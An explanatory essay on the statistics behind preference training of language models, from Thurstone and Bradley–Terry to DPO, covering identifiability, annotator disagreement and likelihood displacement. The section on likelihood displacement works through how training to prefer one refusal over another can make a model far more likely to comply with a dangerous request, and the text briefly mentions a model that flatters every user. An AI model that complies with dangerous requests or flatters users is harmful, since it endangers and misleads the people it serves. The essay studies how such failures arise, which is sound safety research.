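# Paired-comparison statistics and the fragility of preference-trained behavior in language models

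## From human comparisons to a trained language model

A paired comparison is a judgment of which of two items is better. The items can be two soups, two handwriting samples, or two chatbot answers to the same question, and the judge reports only the winner. Psychologists built a mathematical theory of such judgments in the 1920s, and statisticians and economists extended it. Developers now use the same kind of data to train large language models, which are programs that produce text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. People or other AI systems pick the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they picked.

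*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method for this, known as DPO. Its loss function, which training minimizes, is derived directly from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that is almost a century old. The older theory therefore applies directly to DPO, giving conditions under which comparisons determine a score and predicting where small changes in the data should cause problems.

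### Comparisons instead of ratings

Comparing two answers avoids much of the inconsistency that comes from rating each one, say from 1 to 10. One judge's 7 is another judge's 5, and the same judge may grow stricter over an afternoon, but a judge who is generous to both answers still puts them in the same order. The statistician Ralph Bradley, co-developer of the Bradley–Terry model, also recommended paired comparisons for experiments that lack a natural measuring scale (Bradley, 1982, *Paired Comparisons*). He had come to the method through work on taste and smell, where judges get tired if they must assess many samples at once.

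Direct comparisons can be more accurate than ratings, even though a set of ratings can be sorted and so seems to contain every comparison and more. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly asked either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings and counted mistakes. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate and took less time on all seven tasks, so people evidently do not compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparisons and 46% for numbers, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds.

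For text the advantage looks smaller. The task closest to judging chatbot answers was evaluating advertising taglines. It had no correct answers, so Shah and colleagues measured how often judges disagreed, and found 29% disagreement for comparisons and 31% for ratings. Comparisons were still quicker (251 seconds against 342), but each one carries only one bit of information, less than a rating. Whether they give better estimates overall depends on how much less noisy they are. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a criterion for this based on the two noise levels and the range of the true qualities. With enough data, the criterion doesn't depend on the number of items or judgments.

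Language-model developers can also ask people to write good answers themselves. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Many readers can pick the better of two summaries of a legal ruling without being able to write either.

### A score plus noise

Judges contradict themselves. Shown the same two handwriting samples on Monday and Thursday, a teacher may choose differently. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used this inconsistency as a measuring instrument. He supposed that each item provokes a reaction that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge prefers whichever item provokes the higher reaction at that moment. In modern notation, item i has a fixed score s_i, the judge's momentary impression is

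u_i = s_i + ε_i,

with ε_i a random error, and i beats j when u_i is larger than u_j. If the scores lie far apart, the noise rarely reverses the order. If they lie close together, it often does. The proportion of wins therefore measures the distance between the scores.

Thurstone assumed that the errors were normally distributed. In his general law, each item can have its own amount of noise and the two errors in a comparison can be correlated, but this leaves more unknowns than observations. He therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In the last, Case V, every item has the same amount of noise and the errors are uncorrelated. If one item beats another 75% of the time, Case V places it about 0.95 standard deviations of a single item's error above the other. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". The models behind preference training also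 assume equal noise, for answers that differ in length, topic and difficulty.

He also thought it was safe to pool the verdicts of many judges unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". The law needs no outside standard of correctness because, as *Three Psychophysical Laws* explains, it uses proportions of similar judgments, which need not be correct.

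Economists derived the same structure in a different way and call it random utility. In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a standard textbook, Train splits the benefit of an option into a part the researcher observes and a part the researcher does not. The chooser may be perfectly consistent, because the randomness represents what the researcher doesn't know. A 75% preference for A could therefore mean that every judge wavers and chooses A three times in four, or that three quarters of the judges always choose A. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases.

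### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a simpler one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A score difference of 1.1 gives about 75%, or odds of three to one, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90%, or nine to one. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), with the natural logarithm, and under Bradley–Terry they equal the score difference exactly: log 3 is about 1.1.

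The Bradley–Terry model can also be described as score plus noise. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe a psychological derivation from the 1960s in which many small stimuli make up a sensation. If the sensation is their average, its distribution approaches the normal curve and Thurstone's model follows. If it is their maximum, the limit is typically a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution, and Bradley–Terry follows. The two models fit most data about equally well and differ noticeably only at the extremes. If a given score gap means the higher-scoring item is preferred 75% of the time, a gap four times as large raises that to 98.8% under Bradley–Terry and 99.7% under Thurstone's Case V.

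Both models restrict which combinations of probabilities are possible. In Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at three to one and B beats C at three to one, A must beat C at nine to one. Four items form six pairs, and three score differences determine all six probabilities. Bradley illustrates this with 372 taste tests of four versions of a product. Tasters chose the second version over the first in 112 of 140 trials (80%), and the fitted scores give 83%. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but the scores imply that the third would win 62% of the time. A statistical test did not reject the model. In Bradley's experience the model usually fitted food and consumer data, and where it failed, one product often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

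The scores have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change any probability. They also can't reproduce a rock–paper–scissors pattern, in which each item loses to another, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Preference training rarely starts from scratch. A developer first trains a model on a great mass of text and then usually applies supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of given target answers. For this purpose a language model is a policy: a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. The model builds an answer out of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The supervised loss for one example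 is

L_SFT = −log π(y|x) = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

If the model gives each token of a 100-token target a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 10.5. At 0.95 it is about 5.1, and it reaches zero only when the target has probability 1. Other answers matter only because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the target's probability lowers their total probability.

Over a large dataset this loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mix of answers in the data, which is not always what a developer wants. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should represent the misconception but should not assert it half the time. Developers can use comparisons to select among the outputs a model can already produce.

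### The reward model and the KL penalty

The older way to use comparisons has two more stages. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described a version for agents acting in an environment. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, and the method normally assumes that the environment supplies that reward. In the 2017 work, a person instead compared short segments of the agent's behavior, and the aim was to learn the person's preferences from as few comparisons as possible.

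For language models the procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The supervised model generates two answers to each prompt and a judge marks one as preferred (y_w, for "winning") and the other as rejected (y_l, for "losing"). Developers then train a reward model r(x,y), a network that assigns a score to any prompt and answer. Its loss is Bradley–Terry with the network's outputs as scores:

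L_R = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

A product test estimates one score per product, whereas a reward model computes scores from the text of the answers, so it can score answers that no judge has seen. This is why reward models are useful, but those scores are extrapolations and can be wrong.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn high scores without straying far from where it began. The starting model, kept fixed, is the reference policy π_ref. KL divergence measures the distance: it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. The objective, averaged over prompts, is to maximize

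E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the policy's own answers and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of departure. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. They also call the whole procedure complex and often unstable.

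### Deriving DPO

DPO aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation begins with the policy that would be optimal if the reward were known. For a single prompt, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the average over π of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β.

Now define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

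π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The normalizing constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π_opt, the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, and log Z(x) does not depend on π, so π_opt is the best policy.

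Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference policy gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, and the reward gap is 1.1 in B's favor, so judges prefer B three times in four. The optimal policy then gives B 43% with β = 1, 69% with β = 0.5, and 99.99% with β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners of the same comparisons would converge to 75% for B.

The formula for π_opt is useless for direct computation, because nobody can sum over all possible answers to find Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

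r(x,y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It contains nothing but the probabilities of two language models. The second term is still intractable, but Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both answers. It cancels. What remains is

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β [log(π_opt(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_opt(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

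The last step puts the policy under training, π, in the place of π_opt. The square bracket then becomes the trained margin Δ: how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. The Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice is σ(βΔ), and the loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(βΔ).

Training starts from the reference policy, so Δ begins at zero and the loss at log 2, about 0.69. Each update pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a weight of β σ(−βΔ) that shrinks as the pair comes into the right order. This weight matters a good deal, because when Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that raises one answer's probability and lowers the other's without it, some of the resulting summaries degenerated into repeating the word "when".

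Their proof that DPO loses no generality requires a reference policy that gives every answer some probability, and the equivalence with the KL objective applies to a policy that has reached the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) stress in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the KL constraint holds at the optimal solution but does not restrain the policy before it gets there. The DPO loss has no KL term. For each pair, it includes only the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two answers.

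### Notation, and a warning about β

| Symbol or term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the prompt |
| y_w, y_l | the preferred and the rejected answer |
| π | the policy: the language model under training |
| π_ref | the reference policy: the fixed starting model |
| r(x,y) | the reward, or score, of an answer |
| reward gap | the difference between the true or assumed scores of two answers |
| σ | the logistic function |
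| Δ | the trained margin |
| β | the KL coefficient: the factor that multiplies Δ in the DPO loss |

These letters have other meanings elsewhere in the literature. Bradley uses π_i for the exponential of a score, Thurstone uses σ for a standard deviation, and Train uses β for the weights on an option's observed features.

The letter β causes the most confusion, because some papers on preference training use it for the inverse quantity, a factor that multiplies the reward, so a larger β takes the policy further from the reference. Other papers keep the DPO formula but describe a larger β as stronger pressure from the preferences. A larger β does make the first updates larger, because it multiplies Δ in the loss, but it also means that a smaller Δ is enough to fit the same preference. To represent a 75% preference, βΔ must equal 1.1, which takes a Δ of 11 at β = 0.1 but only 2.2 at β = 0.5.

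The direction is easy to confuse, even within a single work. Raheja and Pochhi blame overly strong KL penalties for mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's answers, but later state a theorem in which removing the penalty puts all probability on one answer. The formula for π_opt supports the theorem. From here on, β means the factor that multiplies Δ, and in theory a larger β keeps the optimum closer to the reference policy. Real training can behave differently because it stops short of the optimum.

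### What "fragile" means

A trained behavior is fragile when a small change in the data, the settings, the random seed or later training produces a large change in the model's output, such as the share of dangerous requests it refuses. The random seed is the number that fixes chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. A jump in the loss alone does not count as fragility. Bad behavior can be robust, as when a model flatters every user after every training run. Supervised training is also sensitive to some of these changes, so showing that preference training is especially fragile requires testing both methods under the same changes.

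This differs from the stability that Rafailov and colleagues claim for DPO, by which they mean that it trains without reinforcement learning and with little tuning. In their summarization test, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for the reinforcement-learning method, and DPO's performance dropped less when they sampled text from the model more randomly. Neither result shows the effect of a small change to the pairs or a further round of training.

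Preference-trained behavior can be fragile for several separate reasons. Comparisons leave some scores undetermined, and accidents of training may then determine them. The DPO loss constrains the difference between two answers' scores, so the preferred answer can become less probable while the loss improves, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Near-certain preferences imply very large score differences, which are hard to estimate from small samples, and the trained margin need not match the strength of the underlying preference. Judges' preferences may form cycles that no scores can represent. Which answers are compared can change the result, and so can β. Later training may also erase a behavior that looked secure.

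## What comparisons can and cannot determine

Even if a developer could collect unlimited judgments of the same pairs, and so learn every win probability exactly, some questions about the scores would still have no answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the probabilities of the data determine it uniquely. More data of the same kind can't determine a quantity that isn't identifiable. A fitted model will still contain a value for it, but that value comes from a convention or an accident of training.

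Identifiability depends on which pairs the judges compared, so Fang and colleagues define it relative to the comparison graph. Each point in this graph is an item, and a line joins two items if a judge compared them.

### No zero and no unit

Comparisons determine Bradley–Terry scores only up to an added constant, so analysts fix the zero by convention. Some set a chosen reference item's score to zero, and others make all the scores sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) proved in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that the sum convention gives the smallest total variance. Under the reference convention, a reference item that took part in few comparisons makes every other score more uncertain. The gaps between scores are the same under both conventions.

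Judges of language models compare answers to the same prompt, so their labels determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant, as Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* An answer that scores 3 may be worse than an answer to another prompt that scores 1, and the labels look the same whether the answers to a prompt are both excellent or both terrible. The constant doesn't affect the optimal policy π_opt, because adding it to all the rewards for one prompt multiplies every term exp(r(x,y)/β) and Z(x) by the same factor. But it matters if a developer treats reward scores as absolute grades, for example by discarding every answer that scores below zero.

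The unit is just as arbitrary. If c is the size of the judges' noise, the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = σ((s_i − s_j)/c).

A score gap of 2 with noise 1 gives the higher-scoring item an 88% chance of being chosen, and so does a gap of 4 with noise 2. Choices alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because multiplying all the scores and the noise by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) therefore treats the noise as fixed instead of estimating it. The usual Bradley–Terry formula sets the noise, c, to 1, so its scores measure quality in units of noise.

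Noise in the judges' labels affects how far DPO moves the policy. Suppose two developers collect labels on the same two answers, whose true gap is 2. Careful judges with noise 1 prefer the better answer 88% of the time, and hurried judges with noise 2 prefer it 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the trained margin that fits the labels is 20 for the careful judges and 10 for the hurried ones, so hiring hurried judges has the same effect as doubling β. The labels don't show whether the judges were careless or the answers were close. DPO will also move the policy less on prompts that are harder to judge, even when the true gap is the same.

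### Answers that nobody linked

When the comparison graph splits into disconnected pieces, adding a constant to every score in one piece does not change the fit, so the data cannot determine how answers in different pieces compare. For example, judges might compare four answers to one prompt, A with B 20 times and C with D 20 times, without any comparisons across the two pairs. If C beats D 15 times, the estimated gap between their scores is log 3, or about 1.1. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D leaves the predicted probabilities for both pairs unchanged. C may be the best of the four answers, or C and D may both be far worse than B, and more judgments of the same two pairs would not show which.

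A different difficulty arises when A beats B all 20 times. The gap between their scores is identifiable, meaning that enough judgments would determine it, but these 20 don't. If A's true chance of winning is 95%, the gap is log 19, or about 2.9. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the scores that make the observed results most probable. The probability of 20 straight wins keeps rising as the gap grows, from 0.38 at a gap of 3 to 0.87 at 5 and 0.999 at 10, so no finite gap fits best. Such a streak can happen by chance, since an answer with a 95% chance of winning each time has a 36% chance of winning 20 times in a row.

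In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. gave the exact condition for a finite estimate. For every division of the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other at least once. Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of each judgment, it must be possible to follow the arrows from any item to any other, a property called strong connectivity. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) states that the scores are identifiable if and only if the comparison graph is connected, and that maximum likelihood gives a finite estimate if and only if the graph of wins is strongly connected. The researcher controls the comparison graph by choosing the pairs, but the graph of wins also depends on the judges' answers.

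More judgments of the four answers show how the two requirements come apart:

| Judgments | Identifiable gaps | Estimated lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| A–B 20:0, C–D 15:5 | A–B and C–D only | infinite |
| The same, plus B–C 12:8 | all | infinite |
| The same, plus A–D 19:1 | all | 3.2 |

The comparisons of B with C connect the graph, but A has still never lost, so its estimated lead is infinite. D's single victory over A, one judgment out of 80, completes a circuit and brings the estimate down to a moderate 3.2.

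Statisticians can keep estimates finite by penalizing large scores or by assuming in advance that such scores are unlikely. Li and Xu point out that when the data alone would give an infinite estimate, the size of the finite one depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. If one group of items has never been compared with the rest, or has never won a comparison against them, Wu and colleagues think it more reasonable to analyze the groups separately.

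A graph can also be only barely connected. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes the resulting error by treating each comparison as a one-unit resistor in an electrical circuit. Repeated comparisons of a pair act as resistors in parallel and lower the resistance between the two items, while resistances along a chain add up. The pair-specific part of the paper's error bound grows with the square root of the resistance between the two items. With 20 comparisons per link, the path from A to D through B and C has a resistance of 3/20, compared with 1/20 if A and D were compared directly 20 times, so this part of the bound is about 1.7 times as large.

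The rest of the bound depends on the algebraic connectivity of the whole graph, which is zero when the graph is in separate pieces and small when only a few comparisons join two large groups. The bounds of Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo also worsen as algebraic connectivity falls. They worsen as the largest score gap among the compared items grows, so comparing items with very different scores is a poor way to connect the graph.

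### One pair per prompt

According to Han, Goyal and Ma, a common way to build a preference dataset is to generate a few answers to each prompt and label either one pair or all the pairs. Both difficulties are extreme when each prompt has one pair and one judgment. If every answer is an item with its own score, 100,000 prompts make a graph of 200,000 points and 100,000 separate lines. No winner has ever lost, so no pair meets Ford's condition. The data contain one bit about the gap between the two scores in each pair, and the best-fitting gap is always infinite. In DPO, matching it would require an infinite trained margin. Labeling all the pairs among several answers connects the answers to the same prompt but not the answers to different prompts, and a newly written answer is not connected to any other.

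This picture leaves out the main advantage of a neural network. A reward model or a DPO policy uses the same parameters for every answer, so a judgment about one prompt changes the scores for others.

Li and Xu prove that shared feature weights can restore identifiability even when the comparison graph is disconnected, and they give an example with four items and two features. In a concrete version of it, an answer earns w_1 points for citing a source and w_2 points for being concise. Answer 1 does neither, answer 2 does both, answer 3 is only concise and answer 4 only cites a source. Judges compare 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The gap between 2 and 1 is w_1 + w_2, and the gap between 4 and 3 is w_1 − w_2. If answer 2 beats answer 1 88% of the time and answer 4 beats answer 3 73% of the time, then w_1 + w_2 = 2 and w_1 − w_2 = 1, so w_1 = 1.5 and w_2 = 0.5. Answer 2 must therefore lead answer 4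 by 0.5 and beat it 62% of the time, although nobody compared them.

In general, comparisons determine the weights only if any change in the weights would change at least one of the compared gaps. For a linear model like this one, the differences between the paired answers must point in as many independent directions as there are free weights. Real data can easily violate this condition. If the answer that cites a source is also the concise one in every pair, the judgments determine w_1 + w_2 but not w_1 and w_2 separately. Similarly, if the more accurate answer is always the longer one, comparisons can't show whether judges reward accuracy or length, and a model trained on them may favor either.

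The argument also requires the weights to be the same for every prompt. Conciseness may be worth half a point in a coding question and nothing in a bedtime story, in which case a comparison on one carries no information about the other. The true scores must also have the assumed form. If each answer also has a free score of its own, the benefit disappears, because that score can absorb any effect of the answer's fixed features, as Fang and colleagues explain. Even an identifiable model may have no finite estimate. If some set of weights puts every observed winner above its loser, multiplying those weights by ten fits the data still better. Such a set usually exists when a model has more weights than comparisons.

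Large language models have billions of weights, and a preference dataset of 100,000 pairs supplies at most 100,000 independent constraints, so the data can't identify every weight even though all the pairs share the same weights. Theoretical work on DPO relies on assumptions to make the parameters identifiable. Han, Goyal and Ma let the parameters vary only in directions that would affect at least one of the available comparisons, and they assume that the family of policies contains the optimal one. Li and Xu show how to add constraints until a single set of weights remains, without changing any probability for the pairs that judges saw. Other constraints would fit those pairs equally well and could give different predictions for new pairs.

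In a real training run, the pretrained network and the training algorithm determine this choice. It may be reasonable, since a network that has learned a lot about language tends to represent similar answers in similar ways. Experiments are needed to show how well the scores carry over to new answers.

### Reward gaps and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the observation that a model orders two answers correctly whenever the error in its estimated reward gap is smaller than the true gap. Accuracy on new pairs should therefore depend on the size of the true gaps, called margins, and on how accurately the gaps can be estimated from the training comparisons.

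The second factor extends connectivity to models with shared parameters. For any two score functions that the model could represent, we can divide how much they disagree about the gaps in the training pairs by how much they disagree about answers in the test. Connectivity, written λ, is the lowest value this ratio can take. If λ is close to zero, two functions can agree on nearly everything in the training data and still rank the test answers differently. For a plain table of scores, λ is proportional to the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph, so it is zero when the graph is disconnected.

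Their main theorem says that, with high probability, accuracy is at least

P(|reward gap| ≥ k) − D·C / (k²λ),

for whatever threshold k makes this largest. The first term is the share of test pairs whose true gap is at least k. The second limits how often the estimation error reaches k, where D is a constant and C shrinks with more data and grows with the flexibility of the model. Raising k makes such errors rarer but leaves fewer pairs to count on. The theorem assumes that the labels follow Bradley–Terry and that the true score function is one the model can represent.

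It also assumes that scores stay within fixed limits, and C rises steeply as those limits widen. Larger gaps help only up to a point, because a label that is almost certain in advance gives little information about whether the gap is 6 or 10.

The researchers tested the effect of reward gaps on artificial data with 16 items and known scores between −1 and 1. They trained one set of small neural networks on labels generated from these scores. For another set, they first replaced the scores with evenly spaced ranks, which keeps the order but makes the smallest gap as large as possible (2/16). The networks trained on evenly spaced scores ordered more pairs correctly, especially pairs whose original scores were closest, though their advantage shrank as training data increased. These results support the theorem, but a developer can't apply the same treatment to real answers, because doing so requires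 knowing the right order in advance.

In another test on artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected answers from very bad to very good. Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. But high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, because the measure describes the worst case over all the functions a model could represent, and the true scores may be far from it. Deliberately increasing connectivity helped only when the reward gaps were already large enough.

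Their experiment with real preference data used four public datasets. For each one, they took 10,000 pairs and trained a linear reward model on top of the fixed internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They then tested all four reward models on the same pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, after a stronger reward model had labeled those pairs afresh. The results are averages over five random seeds:

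| Training data | Learned reward gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

If reward gaps alone determined accuracy, SHP would come last. Its high connectivity may explain why it came second. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, whereas the test covers general requests, so the differences within their pairs matter less on the test. Connectivity alone doesn't determine accuracy either, since SHP has the highest connectivity but UltraFeedback has the best accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead to its larger reward gaps.

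Connectivity and gap size together still don't explain why HH-RLHF ranks below PKU-SafeRLHF. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity and slightly larger gaps, yet its accuracy is 0.8 points lower. That difference is small compared with the variation between seeds, but the theory suggests HH-RLHF should have a clear advantage. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. The gaps in the table come from the trained reward models, while the theorem concerns the true gaps, which nobody can observe.

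The connectivity figures also warrant caution. Connectivity is 1 by definition when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scored about 0.0009 on its own test set. This is probably because the measure depends on the single worst direction among thousands, which is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs. With four datasets and two explanatory factors, the experiment shows that connectivity is a plausible warning sign of poor data, but not that it can predict accuracy.

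### When annotators want different things

So far we have assumed one true set of scores. If annotators differ, comparisons also leave open whose scores the model has learned. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of users like answer 2 slightly better than answer 1, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The other 10% find answer 2 offensive and give it −10, against 0.5 for answer 1. Answer 1 has the higher average reward (0.5 against −0.1), but answer 2 wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO favors it. Answer 2 would also win 56% of the time in a population where everyone likes it better by 0.24, so anonymous labels can't distinguish the two populations, even though answer 2 really is the better choice in the second.

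A 75% preference, as noted earlier, can come from judges who all waver or from two camps with settled, opposite views. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that some annotators have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. A 50–50 split could therefore come from annotators who each lean one way or the other from moment to moment, from two equal and settled camps, from annotators with no preference, or from any mixture of these. A developer would want to respond differently in each case, perhaps by averaging out the noise, training different models for the two camps, or asking a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on anonymous binary labels can tell such populations apart better than a coin toss.

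Other kinds of labels can distinguish settled camps from waverers and from people who don't care. When the same annotators see the same pair again, members of settled camps repeat their choices, while waverers contradict themselves half the time. In general, the rate at which annotators disagree with each other minus the rate at which they disagree with themselves is exactly half the variance in preference between annotators. Repetition doesn't distinguish waverers from people who don't care, since both contradict themselves equally often, but a "no preference" button does. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably choose among the three responses only with both kinds of extra data. However, the simulated annotators answered independently each time. Real annotators may remember their earlier choices, which would make them look more settled than they are.

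These impossibility results treat each pair of answers separately. If every camp follows its own Bradley–Terry model, the pattern across many pairs can reveal more. Fang and colleagues report that such mixtures are not identifiable in general, but that a mixture of two camps is identifiable for almost all parameter values if judges compare every pair among at least five items. A count of the unknowns suggests why five is the threshold. With five items, each of the two camps has four score differences, and the relative size of the camps is the ninth unknown. Five items form ten pairs, which give ten probabilities. Four items give seven unknowns but only six probabilities. A dataset with one pair per prompt falls far short of this requirement, unless shared parameters make up for it.

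*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites similar results for DPO as a reason to collect richer labels than a choice between two answers. One easy addition is the time each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that the average preference of a mixed, anonymous group can be estimated from choices and response times together, but not from choices alone. The method relies on a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up in the annotator's mind until it reaches a threshold, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. It also requires all annotators to have the same threshold. Some people are more careful than others, and the method could treat their slowness as indifference.

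## Why a pairwise loss can lower the probability of the preferred answer

Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, it can decrease at every step while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Several research groups had observed this by 2024. That year, *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues) named it likelihood displacement and worked out when it happens. The paper calls it benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

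### Ratio and absolute probability

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt: the preferred one, the rejected one and a third that no judge has seen. The table shows the starting point and two possible results of training, with β = 0.1.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Third | DPO loss | Supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Outcome A | 60% | 6% | 34% | 0.58 | 0.51 |
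| Outcome B | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.58 | 1.61 |

In both outcomes the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one. The trained margin Δ is therefore log 10, or about 2.3, in both, and the DPO loss is the same in A and B for any given β. The supervised loss depends only on the probability of the preferred answer, so it falls in outcome A and rises in outcome B. A developer who monitors only the DPO loss, or the share of pairs ranked correctly, can't tell A from B.

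The objective behind DPO, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, does distinguish outcomes A and B. The KL divergence is 0.26 in A and 0.39 in B, and the average reward depends on how good the third answer is. If the third answer were better than the preferred one, B could even be the optimal policy. But the pair contains no information about the third answer, and the DPO loss has no term for it.

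### Displacement requires shared parameters

The loss doesn't favor outcome B either. Which outcome training reaches depends on how the model's parameters connect the answers.

Displacement from a single pair would be impossible if each answer had its own independent parameter, called a logit, and a probability proportional to the exponential of that logit. A gradient step on the DPO loss would then raise the preferred answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's logit by the same amount and leave all the others unchanged. The preferred answer's probability would have to rise because its logit would increase relative to every other. In the example, reaching a ratio of ten to one this way gives 65.7% for the preferred answer, 6.6% for the rejected answer and 27.7% for the third.

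A language model has no separate logit for each answer, because the same weights produce all of them. As an extreme example, suppose a model has one adjustable weight, which multiplies an answer's probability by the same factor for each apology it contains. The preferred answer contains one apology and starts at 30%, the rejected answer contains two and starts at 30%, and a third answer contains none and starts at 40%. Training can make the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one only by cutting the factor from 1 to 0.1. After normalization, the preferred answer falls to 6.9% and the rejected answer to 0.7%, while the third rises to 92.4%. If the two compared answers are polite refusals and the third complies with a dangerous request, training the model to prefer one refusal over the other has made it much more likely to comply.

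Supervised training of the same model would raise the probability of the preferred answer only from 30% to 30.2%. It would also raise the probability of the rejected answer to 34.9%, because both answers contain apologies. The model has so few parameters that neither loss gives a good result.

The general case takes one formula. Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, a list showing how fast that log-probability rises as each weight increases, and let g_l be the same for the rejected answer. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the effect of one small DPO step. In terms of log-probabilities, with learning rate η, it is

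change in log π(y_w|x) = ηβσ(−βΔ) (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l),

change in log π(y_l|x) = ηβσ(−βΔ) (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²).

The dot product g_w·g_l is large when the same weight changes raise the probability of both answers. The preferred answer loses probability whenever this product exceeds ‖g_w‖², which can happen only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the preferred answer's. In the apology example, g_w is 0.1 and g_l is 1.1, so the product is 0.11 and ‖g_w‖² is 0.01. A supervised step on the preferred answer changes its log-probability by η‖g_w‖², which is never negative.

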